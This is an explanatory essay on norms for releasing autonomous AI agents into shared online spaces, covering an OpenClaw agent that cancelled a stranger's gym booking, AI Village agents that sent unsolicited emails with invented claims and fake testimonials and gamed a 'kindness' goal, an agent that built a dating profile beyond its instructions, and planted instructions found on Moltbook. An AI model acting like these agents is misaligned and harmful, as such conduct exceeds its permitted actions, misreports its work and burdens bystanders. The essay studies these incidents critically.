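# Safety norms for releasing autonomous AI agents into shared online spaces

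## Agents, the spaces they enter and the people responsible

An AI agent is a language model that someone has given a goal and tools, such as a web browser or an email account, and that chooses its own steps towards the goal. Companies released most of the well-known agents in 2024 and 2025, and by early 2026 anyone could download free software and run one at home. Many agents work on the open internet, where they write to strangers, edit pages that volunteers maintain and fill in forms on other people's websites. Some have wasted those people's time, published attacks on them or taken something that belonged to them. Safety norms for releasing agents are shared expectations about what someone should do before releasing an agent into such places and while it runs there. These norms are new, and people still disagree about most of them.

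### How an agent works

People have struggled for decades to define "agent". After gathering 211 definitions from people on Twitter, the software developer Willison (2025) settled on a short one in *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*: an agent "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal".

Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, illustrates the agent loop with an expense claim in *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026). Say a man comes home from a business trip with a dozen photographed receipts and types "submit these". A program around the model passes it this goal and a list of tools, one to open a photo and another to fill in the company's expense form. The model can only write text, so it writes a request to open the first photo. The program carries out the request and adds the result (a taxi, 23 euros) to the text that the model reads next.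 The model then writes another request. This continues until the model reports that the job is done or that it needs an answer from the man, or until the program stops it.

In Anthropic's example, the expense system then rejects a hotel charge for exceeding a nightly cap. A fixed script would stop there or send the same form again. The model might ask the man whether it should look up the expense policy on the company's shared drive. It might also split the charge over two nights and submit that, because nothing in the loop rules it out. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) describes this kind of shortcut, known as specification gaming, in which an agent technically reaches its goal but defeats the goal's purpose. The Australian Signals Directorate, the country's signals-intelligence and cyber-security agency, wrote the guidance with its counterparts in the United States, Canada,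 New Zealand and Britain. In the guidance's example, an agent with the goal of keeping a system running as long as possible might disable security updates because they require a reboot.

Engineers call the program around the model a harness. United Nations University's *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness* (2026) defines it as the software and settings through which a model receives information, uses tools, resumes interrupted work and affects anything outside itself. Every action therefore passes through code that somebody wrote, and that code can contain a check. It could flag any expense above a hundred dollars or submit nothing until the user confirms.

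### What changes in a shared space

The expense claim concerns one man and his employer, who both chose the arrangement. A shared online space is a site, network or inbox where some of the people never chose to deal with the agent. Examples include Wikipedia, the code-hosting site GitHub and anyone's email inbox.

A gym's online waiting list is a shared space. In August 2026 Australian media reported on a man named Andrew, who works for a company that sells AI products to businesses. He had asked his agent to book him into a popular morning class. The agent ran on OpenClaw, a free program that lets a model act on its own, with Claude as the model. According to IBTimes UK's *AI Assistant Hacked Gym Booking System, Deleted Stranger's Reservation*, it booked him places months further ahead than the gym's rules allowed. Andrew was fourth in the queue for another class when the agent cancelled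 the reservation of the member in first place and gave Andrew the spot. In IBTimes UK's account, he had asked whether he could move up. In Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026), he had told the agent to move him up. He did not ask it to remove anybody in either account. When he told it to undo the cancellation, it could not, and the other member would have had to rejoin at the back. The published account does not suggest that anyone told that member why the booking had vanished.

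*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 30 widely used agents, points out that a chatbot often does harm through users who act on the chatbot's output, whereas an agent can do harm directly.

Scripted bots have acted directly on websites for decades. But a script takes only the steps its author wrote, so someone who reads it can list beforehand what it will do to a gym's booking system. Andrew could not have made such a list for the agent, and neither could Anthropic or OpenClaw's developers.

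An agent can also run day and night, and an incoming email can start it working with nobody at the keyboard. It requires little from the person who runs it, especially little attention. Writing to 300 strangers by hand takes a day, and the tedium protects the strangers by discouraging people from doing it. With an agent, the sender only has to write a sentence, but each recipient still spends a minute reading the message.

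### Five parties

The gym case involves all five parties that matter when an agent enters a shared space. The developer, here Anthropic, trains the model. The framework maker, such as the OpenClaw project, writes the software that turns a model into a continuously running agent. The operator, here Andrew, sets a particular agent running and gives it goals and accounts. The host, here the gym and the supplier of its booking software, runs the space. A bystander, such as the member who lost the place, is someone the agent affects who neither runs it nor agreed to deal with it.

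An invented case helps show who can prevent what. Suppose a woman organising a street party tells her agent to find a band for 12 June and to keep trying until someone says yes. The agent finds a directory of local musicians that two volunteers maintain. It writes to all 300 people listed, and the next morning writes again to those who have not answered. One band replies "maybe". The agent edits the directory to show that band as booked for the day, and the band loses a paid job.

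The developer could not have known about the directory, but it could have trained the model to treat silence as a refusal and not to state unconfirmed things as fact. The framework maker could have made the software hold any message to a new recipient until the operator approved it. The operator could have asked the agent to message five bands once each, given it no way to edit websites, and checked on it that first evening. The volunteers who host the directory could have limited edits from new accounts, which would have saved the band its job but not stopped the emails. The musicians could delete the messages. The band could do nothing about an entry it had not seen, and if the edit carried no name, it would not know whom to complain to afterwards.

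Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues give an older example of this kind in *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, a white paper that OpenAI published at the end of 2023. In their hypothetical, a user asks an agent to buy ingredients for a Japanese cheesecake, and it buys a plane ticket to Japan. They observe that the developer, deployer, user and airline could each have prevented the purchase, so each can blame the others. They propose that at least one person or organisation should be accountable for every uncompensated direct harm. In this example, the user who gave the instruction also loses the money, so she has good reason to be more careful next time. But the party organiser gets her band, and Andrew got his class. When an agent harms a bystander, its operator may never notice the harm, let alone pay for it.

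The literature divides the roles somewhat differently and uses "deployer" inconsistently. For Shavit and colleagues, the deployer builds and runs the system on top of the model, and a separate "user" gives it goals. According to *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), the European Union's AI Act distinguishes model providers, system providers and deployers, and the deployer is whoever uses the system under their own authority. Andrew's position is closest to the deployer's under the Act. Neither scheme gives hosts or bystanders a main role.

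Developers know how their models fail but not what people will do with them, while those who deploy the models know the purpose but often have less technical skill. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) uses this mismatch to argue against placing the whole burden of responsibility on any one party. *Delegation Rights* (2026) suggests that responsibility should fall on the party best placed to prevent, monitor or control the risk. This is of limited help in the street party case, since four parties could each have prevented something. It does single out the organiser, as the agent's operator, on one point, because only the organiser knew the goal and chose to send the agent among strangers.

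However, operators are often the least expert people involved. The physician and bioethicist Adam Schiavi, in Undark's *Autonomous AI Agents Have an Ethics Problem*, writes that OpenClaw's users often do not understand what they are setting in motion. This is a reason to ask a good deal of framework makers too. A company that runs agents on its own servers can watch them and switch them off. The maker of a program that people download can usually do neither, so it influences agents mostly through the default settings, which many users will never change.

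### Norms, laws, rules and technical limits

The gym told its members how far ahead they could book. That was a host's rule, which a host sets for its own space and can enforce by removing people. The booking software did not enforce the rule. If it had, the gym would have had a technical limit, a barrier that holds whether or not anyone has read the rules or cares about them. Many hosts rely on rules alone, because most people follow a website's rules and the few who don't act slowly. An agent may be unaware of the rule, and it quickly finds out what the software will accept.

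IBTimes UK lists three offences in Australia's Commonwealth Criminal Code that cover conduct like that in the gym case. All three require proof that the person knew the access or the change was unauthorised. Andrew had asked for a place in a class. Nobody has reported any charges.

A norm is an expectation that people hold one another to without officials or software to enforce it. They follow it because they agree with it, or because others will think badly of them if they do not. Writing twice to 300 musicians may break no law and no rule of the directory, but most people would still say that the organiser should not have let it happen. In *We need a new ethics for a world of AI agents*, Gabriel, Keeling and colleagues (2025) propose as a starting point that an agent should do nothing that would be illegal for its user to do. They add that the law sometimes does not address a case or is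 ambiguous. Much of what agents do to strangers falls into one of these two categories.

Governments write norms as well as laws. *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Ministry of Digital Development and Information, advises organisations to limit an agent's autonomy and its access to tools and data, and to define when a person must approve its actions. Like the Australian document, this is guidance that organisations are not taken to court for ignoring, though it may still matter in court one day. Shavit and colleagues distinguish their "baseline best practices" from the legal standard of care, which is what a reasonable and prudent party would do and which courts can enforce, but they expect that the practices could become a foundation for that standard.

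### The precautions

Nine precautions come up again and again in the guidance and in the incidents.

- Narrow goals: the operator gives the agent a task with an end and a limit, such as "ask five bands, once each".
- Limited permissions: the agent gets only the accounts and powers that the task needs. For Schiavi "can use email" is already too broad, and he would specify which kinds of message, to whom and for what purpose.
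- Human approval: the harness holds certain actions until a person agrees to them.
- Rate limits: the operator, the framework maker or the host caps how many actions the agent may take in a given time.
- Live monitoring: a person or a second AI system watches the agent's actions as they happen and can block them.
- Activity logs: the software stores a record of what the agent did, for somebody to review afterwards.
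- Identification: the agent's messages and edits carry a mark that tells others an agent made them and, in some proposals, whose agent it is.
- A way to stop the agent: someone can halt it at any time, along with any further agents that it has started.
- Notice to those harmed: the operator tells them what happened and what he or she can put right.

Agent products vary in the controls and disclosures they offer. Of the 30 agents that Staufer and colleagues surveyed, 20 had a documented way to pause or stop them, and four that act autonomously had none. Five had a mode for watching important actions live. Twenty-one had no documented practice of telling people by default that they were dealing with an AI, and six sent web traffic that resembles an ordinary person's browser. The researchers relied on public documents and did not test the products, so some of the missing features may exist.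 Their survey also stops at the end of 2025, before OpenClaw became widely known.

Human approval has a well-known weakness as a safeguard. Anthropic reports that people who get too many approval requests sometimes tune them out. Its coding product can instead show the user a whole plan to approve at the start. That would probably not have helped Andrew, because the chance to cancel somebody's booking seems to have come up midway. *Acting with AI* (2026) proposes a more selective rule, under which an agent must describe an act and get approval before doing it if the act is irreversible, financially material or legally consequential, or if it affects a third party. The cancellation would have required approval on two of these grounds. But someone or something has to recognise such an act in advance, and Andrew's agent told him only afterwards that it should have tested the move first.

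Logs record actions but do not prevent them, so Shavit and colleagues would leave an action to later review only if it is easier to reverse. Live monitoring by a second model can at least double the cost of running the agent, and it may require storing the operator's private data.

Much of the published advice focuses on the operator's own losses. The trade publication Cybersecurity Dive quotes examples from the Australian guidance, which has foreign co-signatories, of actions where an error would be serious enough to require human approval: system resets, network egress (data leaving the organisation's network) and the deletion of critical records. None of the seven practices in the white paper by Shavit and colleagues is to tell the people whom an agent has harmed. After the gym case, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) went further, advising individuals to have a person review and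 approve what an agent does, particularly where it may deal with other users.

### Two questions

The incidents of late 2025 and 2026 raise the question of which precautions an operator owes to the other people in a shared space. An operator might owe them all nine or only a few, and the answer may depend on how much the agent can do and to whom. Some critics want to ban fully autonomous agents, which would make the question moot.

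The other question is whether careless release, roughly releasing an agent without the precautions a reasonable operator would have taken, counts as a safety failure. People who work on AI safety have mostly worried about what models are capable of and how training affects them. An operator's neglect, such as a street-party organiser never checking on her agent, does not fit easily among these concerns, and people disagree about whether it belongs there. If it does, people who test models for dangerous behaviour have reason to study how operators run them too.

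## AI Village: unsolicited emails from an experiment

The non-profit Sage runs AI Village, a project that releases agents on the open internet to study what they do there. It has run every weekday since April 2025. Each agent has its own computer, internet access, a Google account with email, and a group chat with the other agents. Sage gives them a goal, such as raising money for charity or organising an event, and then mostly leaves them alone. By December 2025, the project had about ten agents running, using models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek.

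In *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?* (2026), Sage's Shoshannah Tekofsky explains that standard tests check whether a model can solve a set problem but miss what it does when given a computer and an open-ended goal. Sage is also more open than most operators, letting anyone watch the agents live or read their transcripts, so outsiders could reconstruct what went wrong.

### The first warning

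In October 2025 Sage asked the agents to reduce global poverty as much as they could. The agents built a web tool that checks whether someone qualifies for benefits and began emailing charities about it. In November they built a daily puzzle game and emailed games journalists and podcast hosts. Tekofsky reported in *What Do We Tell the Humans?* on 21 November that the four Claude agents had tried to send about 300 emails within two weeks.

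Most of these emails contained errors or made-up claims. The one charity that answered, Heifer International, turned the tool down twice. One agent inferred from the refusal that Heifer had reviewed the tool, and told the other agents so. Dozens of emails later, an agent claimed that Heifer had validated the tool and was deploying it globally. Some of the emails about the puzzle included testimonials from teachers who did not exist.

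The agents had also made up most of the addresses, so only a few dozen emails reached anyone. Tekofsky's post is about whether the models lie and barely discusses the people who had to read the emails. Sage did not tell the agents to stop. The invented addresses had protected strangers, but that protection would weaken if the agents got better at finding people, and Sage adds new models from the leading companies as they come out.

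An even earlier sign came during a goal in September, when the agents recruited 39 people for an experiment they had designed. Sage had to step in to keep them from misleading participants about payment and ethics board approval.

### Random acts of kindness

On 22 December Adam Binksmith, who co-created the village, gave the agents the holiday goal "do random acts of kindness". AI Digest's *Do random acts of kindness!* (2025), on the site where Sage publishes the project, reproduces his message. He asked for as many acts as possible, for a variety of people, and said an act would count only if the recipient confirmed they appreciated it.

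The agents pursued the number of acts and largely dropped the confirmation, which is a simple kind of specification gaming. They followed a strict checking procedure, but it only established that an email had been sent. According to AI Digest's summary of the week, the tally was 118 acts by 24 December and 157 on Christmas Day, with one clearly warm reply, from a chair-caning business in Canada. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the summary, and Sage warns that it may contain errors. Had the agents applied Binksmith's test, they would have seen from the lack of replies within a day or two that the emails were failing.

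Rob Pike, who co-created the programming language Go, received one of these emails on Christmas Day. Willison (2025), in *How Rob Pike got spammed with an AI slop “act of kindness”*, pieced together what happened from the village's logs. Claude Opus 4.5 took Pike's address from the public record of a code change and, about six minutes later, sent him six paragraphs of thanks. In the half hour before that, it had written to Anders Hejlsberg at Microsoft and to Guido van Rossum, who created Python.

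Pike wrote on the social network Bluesky that he could not remember when he had last been so angry. Van Rossum answered the agent with one word, "Stop." Another developer, Dan Abramov, asked it to tell the whole village that spamming people is not kind. On 26 December Binksmith told the agents not to email anyone who had not contacted them first. Sage had intervened within a day, whereas the operator of an agent called MJ Rathbun later left it running after it had attacked a volunteer.

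### Willison's objection and Binksmith's reply

Willison had read Tekofsky's November post and thought it missed the point. He objected to Sage letting agents send emails that no human had reviewed to people who had nothing to do with the experiment. Agents will obviously make mistakes, he argued, but a flawless email would have been just as objectionable. In his view, a human should always decide whether to take up a stranger's time.

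Binksmith replied that Sage wants to know how well agents perform real tasks, such as running a shop or organising an event in person, and that they need a way to contact people to do so. He thought the emails had wasted very little time. He also conceded that Sage should probably have changed the prompt earlier, when the agents were emailing charities, and that people had reacted more negatively than Sage predicted. In *Legendary Dev Loses His Mind Over AI Agent’s Unsolicited ‘Act of Kindness’*, Hawking also quotes Binksmith calling it "generally valuable and important" to observe how agents pursue open-ended goals.

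The research argument for cold contact is weaker than it looks. The village's best results in 2025 were about $2,000 raised for charity, a 23-person event in a San Francisco park, and 98 subscribers to an agent's newsletter. Tekofsky notes that the agents' audience and customers were often people who already followed the project. These people had chosen to deal with the agents, so an agent can have real-world access without cold contact, although it will reach fewer people.

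### Why the AI notice did not help

The email accurately identified its sender to Pike, with the model's name, a link to the project, and a notice that he was interacting with an AI system whose conversations Sage publishes by default.

But recipients see a notice at the foot of an email only after they have opened it, and it doesn't let them refuse the next one. Disclosing that the thanks came from an AI system was also part of the insult, since Willison thinks such thanks cannot feel meaningful. Using the model's name as the sender also led some people to blame Anthropic, which had no part in the experiment. An agent identifier that named the operator would have corrected this, but Pike would still have received the email.

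Since then, the security expert Bruce Schneier has received emails from agents that openly identify themselves as AI. *AI Agents Are Now Emailing Me with Their Security Concerns* (Schneier, 2026) reproduces two of them. One begins by explaining that its author is an autonomous instance of Claude. Someone had given it a server, $4.75 and 24 hours to turn the money into $10. The operator's three rules covered forgery, borrowed identity and claiming to be human. The agent was honest, but none of the rules kept it from writing to strangers.

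### What an email costs, and whom

A rough calculation can test Binksmith's claim that the emails wasted little time. If 150 people each spent one minute on an email, and their time is worth $60 an hour, they lost two and a half hours in total, worth $150, or $1 each.

Binksmith's *How the AI Village works* puts Sage's spending as of June 2026 at roughly $10,000 a month for computing and infrastructure, over 15 agents and 20 hours a week. With 15 agents, that is about 1,300 agent-hours a month at $7.70 each. Claude Opus 4.5 sent an email about every 15 minutes on Christmas Day, so if costs were similar then, each email cost Sage around $1.90.

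By this measure, Sage spent nearly twice what the recipients lost, and Binksmith is right that the total was small. But this depends on two conditions that are unlikely to hold for other operators.

The first is the price of sending an email. The village's agents worked slowly, clicking through Gmail one button at a time. An agent that sends mail with a single command might do it for two cents, and each recipient would then lose time worth fifty times that. The operator also spends less time than the readers do. If Binksmith spent ten minutes on his message to the agents, that is four seconds for each email, while each reader spends sixty. *Laying it on thick* (Sloan, 2026) reports a sharp rise in promotional email that seems to come from a prompt to find 500 people and write each a customised message. At a minute per reader, that prompt uses more than eight hours of other people's time and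 takes the operator a minute to type.

The second is that Sage was one operator. Agents that look for programmers to thank will tend to pick the same famous ones. If a thousand operators set this goal and each had an agent that sent van Rossum one email, he would lose almost 17 hours at a minute per email. emailexpert's *When AI Kindness Feels Like Spam*, written for people who send email professionally, calls cold outreach an "attention tax" that AI has made easier to impose. A norm has to work when many operators follow it, so it can't allow an email just because it takes only a minute of the recipient's time.

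### Four ways to stop it

Sage's first fix was to add a rule about email to the agents' prompt. Such a rule is easy to add and works immediately if the model obeys, and Binksmith reported that the agents were complying. But it covers only the behavior its author anticipated. Some agents began contributing code to other people's projects instead, and 37 minutes after the email rule, Binksmith had to forbid comments and proposed changes on GitHub as well.

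Sage would still need the instruction if it removed the email accounts, because an agent with a full computer and a browser could register for free webmail. Willison realised this after first thinking that Sage should have removed the accounts, which looks more reliable. Removal would also prevent the agents from answering people who write to them.

Sage later began requiring human approval, and by June 2026 agents had to submit the recipient and text before contacting a real person or posting on a website meant for people. Sage staff approve a message only if it would provide substantial value to the recipient. Binksmith explains that the agents often overestimated or ignored this value. Agents need no approval to reply to someone who wrote first. The rule was still in force when the village extended its day to eight hours, according to the AI Village newsletter's version of the same page.

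Approval requires some attention from the operator again. At 30 seconds a message, 150 emails would have taken Sage 75 minutes, and somebody would probably have asked by the twentieth whether to send the rest. But when Sage refuses, the system only prompts the agent not to write, so this fix also relies on the agent obeying. A harness that held the message until Sage approved it would be stronger. The person approving can also misjudge the recipient as badly as the agent does. People's reactions surprised Binksmith, so he might well have approved the email to Pike if an agent had asked him on Christmas Eve.

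An opt-in list is the only one of the four fixes that leaves the decision to the recipient. After a member of the public suggested one, the agents built a web form on 26 December where people could request help, with consent boxes and a rate limit. They asked Binksmith to approve it and had no answer by the end of the day. An opt-in list reaches only people who have heard of the project and like the idea, which limits what an agent can achieve and what a researcher can learn. In the village's second fundraiser, in May 2026, the agents raised $510, about a quarter of the previous year's total. In *More capable AI, less money raised*, Tekofsky (2026) attributes this mainly to fewer people following along, and adds that the agents promoted the fundraiser mostly to other AIs.

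A sensible policy for an operator in Sage's position is to require approval for an agent's first message to any one person and opt-in for messages to many people. The prompt instruction is also useful, mostly because the agent will come across channels that nobody listed.

### The Zurich experiment on Reddit

Sage disclosed the AI but did not review the emails. A year earlier, researchers linked to the University of Zurich had reviewed AI-written comments but not disclosed the AI. They posted the comments from November 2024 to March 2025 on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum with almost four million users. Users of the forum state an opinion, invite others to argue against it, and award a "delta" to any comment that changes their mind.

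*Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), an extended abstract, describes the researchers' method. Their system followed fixed steps, so it was not an agent in the full sense. For each suitable post, it drafted 16 replies, had a model pick the best through a knockout tournament, and posted the winner after a random delay that made it look human. It randomly assigned each post to one of three conditions. In the first, the models saw only the post. In the second, they also received the author's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics, which another model had guessed from the author's last 100 posts and comments. In the third, the researchers used a model they had trained on comments that had earned deltas.

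The researchers commented on 1,061 posts but analysed only 478, discarding those that had since disappeared. The delta rate was 17% for generic comments, 18% for personalised ones and 9% for those from the trained model, against about 3% for human commenters. The error ranges for generic and personalised comments overlap almost entirely, so profiling people without their knowledge, the most intrusive part of the study, had no clear effect on the delta rate. Pursuit's *We can’t tell if we’re being persuaded by a person*, from the University of Melbourne, criticises the study for lacking controls for bots, trolls and deleted posts, so even the large gap between AI and human comments is less certain than it appears.

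A researcher screened every comment for harm before it was posted. The accounts still posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, according to the moderators' statement in Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025). The forum bans AI-generated comments. The researchers admitted breaking this rule and apologised, but argued that disclosure would have made the study unfeasible and that the topic was important enough to justify it. Willison, in *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments*, gave them some credit for the human review but still called the comments slop, his word for unrequested AI content.

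The moderators told the forum about the experiment on 26 April 2025, after more than a month of exchanges with the researchers. Reddit suspended the accounts, and its chief lawyer, Ben Lee, called the experiment "improper and highly unethical" and announced formal legal demands (404 Media, *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*). The researchers had written that no user ever voiced a suspicion that AI was involved. But Reddit told Research Live that it had identified most of the accounts before the disclosure and had since improved its detection (*Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study*).

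### What the ethics review did

The abstract states that the university's ethics committee had approved the study. But according to the university's account in Swissinfo's *How a fake news study tested ethical research boundaries*, the committee saw the plan in April 2024 and called it "exceptionally challenging". It advised the researchers to inform participants as much as possible and to comply fully with the platform's rules. They did neither, and were not required to, because the committee's assessments are only recommendations. A university spokeswoman explained in a report held by the AI Incident Database that they have no legal force.

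The moderators, quoted in Search Engine Journal, also object that the researchers switched from the values-based arguments the ethics committee had considered to personalised ones without another review. The university disclaims responsibility, saying the lead researcher left in September 2024 and began the experiment only afterwards, but its ethics committee still gave that researcher a formal warning. The committee first told the moderators that the risks were minimal and that suppressing publication would be disproportionate. After the outcry, the researchers apologised fully and decided not to publish, and the committee promised stricter reviews and coordination with online communities before any such experiment.

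### What research on bystanders requires

Researchers do not always need consent to study what people do online. The moderators of r/changemyview did not complain about OpenAI's research on AI persuasion, which used a downloaded copy of the forum's posts. Even reading public posts can upset people, though. Retraction Watch's *Do you need informed consent to study public posts on social media?* describes a team that withdrew its paper after the community it had studied complained. The r/changemyview moderators distinguished between observing members and manipulating them. The Zurich accounts and the village's emails both fall into the second category because they acted on people.

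Gillian Murphy and Ciara Greene, who study misinformation, accept that researchers may have to disguise the exact purpose of a study, Swissinfo reports. But they expect researchers to tell people at the outset that they are taking part in research, get explicit consent to use their data and avoid harming them. The Zurich team could have recruited volunteers and told them that some accounts in a discussion would be AI, without saying which ones. The results would have been less natural, but the researchers would have had the participants' permission.

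The researchers could also have asked the moderators, who say they gladly help researchers who approach them first. The moderators would probably have refused. One reader who commented on Retraction Watch's report borrowed an idea from the ethicist Sissela Bok: ask members in general terms whether they would accept deceptive research in their forum, without mentioning a particular study. The reader expected most to say no. If so, the researchers had no case for going ahead, because the burden would fall on people who had declined it. Gilbert, Zimmer and Matias, in *A Case For Ethical and Transparent Research Experiments in the Public Interest*, call the experiment plainly unethical, but they do not want it to discredit experiments that researchers run openly.

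Sage studies the agents, not the people they write to, so the usual rules for research participants do not obviously cover Pike. Yet his reply would have gone online by default, and in June 2026 Sage opened more than a year of the village's transcripts to researchers. A person who can avoid publication only by not replying has not really consented to it.

Sage could learn much of what it wants to know without sending the emails. An approval request already records whom the agent chose, what it wrote and why it thought the message worth sending. Sage could have learned from 150 drafts, without sending them, that its agents overrate their own thank-you notes. To study how strangers respond, it would have to use volunteers in their place, with some loss of realism. The person who judges that loss should preferably not be the one who wants the results, but at Sage the staff who run the experiment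 also decide which messages go out.

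## OpenClaw and Moltbook: agents released by thousands of private users

Sage had staff who could step in within a day, but private operators usually have nobody watching their agents. Since late 2025, many of them have used OpenClaw, the free program behind the gym booking, often with its default settings.

### What OpenClaw does

The Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger published the first version of OpenClaw on 24 November 2025 under the name Warelay. By January he was calling it Clawdbot. After a trademark complaint from Anthropic, he renamed it Moltbot on 27 January 2026 and OpenClaw three days later. By 2 March the project had 247,000 stars (roughly, bookmarks) on GitHub, and people had made 47,700 copies of its code. In February Steinberger announced that he was joining OpenAI and that a non-profit foundation would look after the project.

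OpenClaw is a harness that connects a language model of the user's choice to files, accounts and chat apps. It has no model of its own and runs on the user's computer or a rented server. *From Agent-Only Social Networks to Autonomous Scientific Research* (2026) reports that OpenClaw can join at least 15 messaging services, including WhatsApp, Slack and Signal. The user gives the agent work by texting it.

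OpenClaw stores an agent's information about itself and its user in plain text files. On first launch, the user names the agent, chooses its personality and adds some personal details. The program saves the personality in a file called SOUL.md. Bau Lab's *OpenClaw AI Agents* explains that this text is already in the model's context when it starts, so the agent doesn't have to choose to read it. Other files hold long-term memories and a log of each day. The agent can edit all of these files, including its own instructions, so its personality may change from the one the user wrote. MJ Rathbun, the agent that attacked a volunteer, had one of these personality files.

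The program also runs the agent when nobody has written to it, a feature OpenClaw's developers call the heartbeat. Every 30 minutes by default, or every hour with some Anthropic logins, the model receives a prompt to look for anything that needs attention. In one version, OpenClaw's setup process creates this job under the name "Proactive check" and switches it on.

### What the default settings leave to the user

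OpenClaw's developers assume that each installation has one trusted user, so by default they let the agent run commands on the computer without asking for approval. They call this default "intentional UX [user experience], not a vulnerability by itself". They also write that no setup is "perfectly secure", advise users to start with the least access that still works, and provide a command that checks for dangerous settings and a strict configuration to copy.

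OpenClaw's *Security*, a later edition of the documentation, describes the defaults as conservative. That is fair for incoming messages. On most chat services, an unknown person who texts the agent gets a pairing code in reply, and the agent does not process the message. Outgoing messages have no similar safeguard. By default, an agent with the messaging tool can write across conversations and services. Even the strict configuration in the earlier edition, which blocks commands altogether, keeps the messaging tools. The settings therefore mostly protect the user and give strangers very little protection from the agent.

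Users also have to monitor what their agents spend. Notebookcheck, a technology news site, reports on someone whose agent made about 25 heartbeat checks overnight at roughly $0.75 each, or nearly $19 in total. Each check sent the model 120,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). At one check every half hour, that is $36 a day. According to the software vendor Kilo, OpenClaw has no hard spending cap, so users must set one with the company that supplies the model. OpenClaw does have a detector for agents stuck repeating an action, but the main part is off by default and only a narrower check is on.

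Those losses fall on the user, who at least installed the program. In February 2026 Jack Luo, a computer science student, found that his agent had gone beyond his instructions to explore what it could do and connect to sites for agents. It had made him a profile on MoltMatch, a dating site where agents act for people, and started screening matches. Another profile on the site used photographs of a Malaysian model who had not consented and, unlike a user, had no settings to change.

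### Moltbook

The entrepreneur Matt Schlicht opened Moltbook, a Reddit-style forum, on 28 January 2026. Only agents are supposed to post, comment and vote, while people read. An owner claimed an agent by posting a message on the social network X, which tied the agent to a person's account. The agent received an access key and a file of instructions with suggested topics, and visited every few hours. Within 72 hours of opening, the site claimed 1.5 million registered agents.

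Nobody could show that an agent had written a given post. Anyone with an agent's key could post under its name, and an owner could dictate what their agent posted. Schlicht had an AI assistant build the site and boasted that he "didn't write one line of code". The site's database was open to the public, and researchers at the security firm Wiz found 1.5 million access keys and 35,000 email addresses in it. It listed only about 17,000 human owners, an average of 88 agents each. The site had no rate limits, so one person with a simple script could register thousands of agents. It went offline on 31 January for about 44 hours and came back with every key reset.

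Later in February, Moltbook added a check meant to keep humans out. Anyone submitting a post must quickly solve a lobster-themed maths puzzle written in garbled text, which a language model reads much faster than a person does. But a person can use a script to send the puzzle to a model and then post anything. Solving the puzzle shows only that the poster has access to a model. No puzzle could show who decided what to write, because the owner of a genuine agent can tell it what to post.

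Meta bought Moltbook on 10 March for an undisclosed sum and moved the Moltbook team into its Superintelligence Labs division. By June the site listed almost 2.9 million registered agents and described 206,839 of them (about 7%) as human-verified.

Nearly everyone on Moltbook sent an agent there on purpose, so releasing one there affects fewer bystanders than in most shared spaces, but the agents can still affect people elsewhere. They read posts by strangers, some of which contain instructions planted for them to follow, and then go back to their owners' email and files. Researchers at the Simula Research Laboratory in Norway found such instructions in 2.6% of the early content. OpenClaw agents have also appeared in places whose users never signed up for them, including Wikipedia, which an agent called TomWikiAssist edited.

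### Do agents restrain each other?

Operators would have slightly less to worry about if agents reliably challenged dangerous advice. In *OpenClaw Agents on Moltbook*, Manik and Wang (2026) looked for such challenges in 39,026 posts and 5,712 comments by 14,490 agents. They counted a post as "action-inducing" if it contained any cue from a list that included "do", "use", "run", "should", "must" and "how to", and 7,173 posts (18.4%) did. They also used keywords to sort the comments into endorsements, warnings ("unsafe", "don't do this"), insults and everything else.

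Warnings made up a larger share of replies to action-inducing posts than of replies to other posts, while endorsements made up a slightly smaller share. Manik and Wang call this selective social regulation but don't quantify the difference in their text. Most comments fell into the "everything else" category, and endorsements outnumbered warnings across the whole sample.

This is thin evidence for agents policing each other. "You should read more poetry" counts as action-inducing, so the 18.4% is a poor measure of danger. The sample also has only one comment for every seven posts, so at least 85% of the posts had none. The archive Manik and Wang used may be missing comments, because by one count the whole site had about 17 per post over its first two weeks. They did not know whether any agent followed the instructions, and they assumed that agents had written everything.

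### Who was really posting?

*The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) tested that assumption using the timing of posts. An OpenClaw agent left to itself wakes on a schedule, whereas a person steps in at irregular times. For each account, Ning Li of Tsinghua University divided the standard deviation of the gaps between posts by their mean. Gaps of 4, 4 and 5 hours give about 0.1, while gaps of ten minutes, one hour and 20 hours give more than 1. Li treats a score below 0.5 as a sign of an agent running by itself and a score above 1 as a sign of human influence.

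Li could only score the 9,838 accounts with five or more posts, which leaves out 82% of the 55,932 accounts that posted. Of the scored accounts, 15.3% looked autonomous, 54.8% looked human-influenced and 29.9% were unclear. These are shares of accounts, not posts, and the regular accounts posted about twice as often.

The method can mislabel agents that people run at home. If an agent posts every four hours until its owner switches the computer off for the weekend, gaps of 4, 4, 4 and 48 hours give a score of about 1.3. Li's method would label this agent human-influenced although nobody had told it what to say. Li had no accounts of known status to test the method on, so he relies mostly on the 44-hour shutdown. Afterward, 87.7% of the accounts that posted in the first six hours had irregular timing, against 36.9% overall. But every agent needed its owner to log it in again, so the early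 returners had attentive owners. Such owners may well prompt their agents more, but that is a further inference.

His evidence on particular episodes is stronger. Four accounts produced about a third of all the comments he collected, nearly all of them on 5 February. When more than one of the four commented on the same post, their comments were typically 12 seconds apart. These comments came from a script, probably run by one person, and a rate limit would have stopped it. None of the six themes that made Moltbook famous, including agents' claims to be conscious and a religion about crustaceans, started with an account that clearly ran by itself.

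For release norms, the exact percentage matters less than the fact that agents do some things in public because a person meant them to and others because a person wasn't paying attention. Better default settings can only help with the second kind of behavior.

### Two weeks in a laboratory

For *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) set up six OpenClaw agents and had 20 AI researchers spend two weeks trying to make them fail. Each agent had an isolated virtual machine, an email account and access to the chat service Discord, and its tools were unrestricted. Four agents used Kimi K2.5 and two used Claude Opus 4.6. The paper describes eleven cases from the test.

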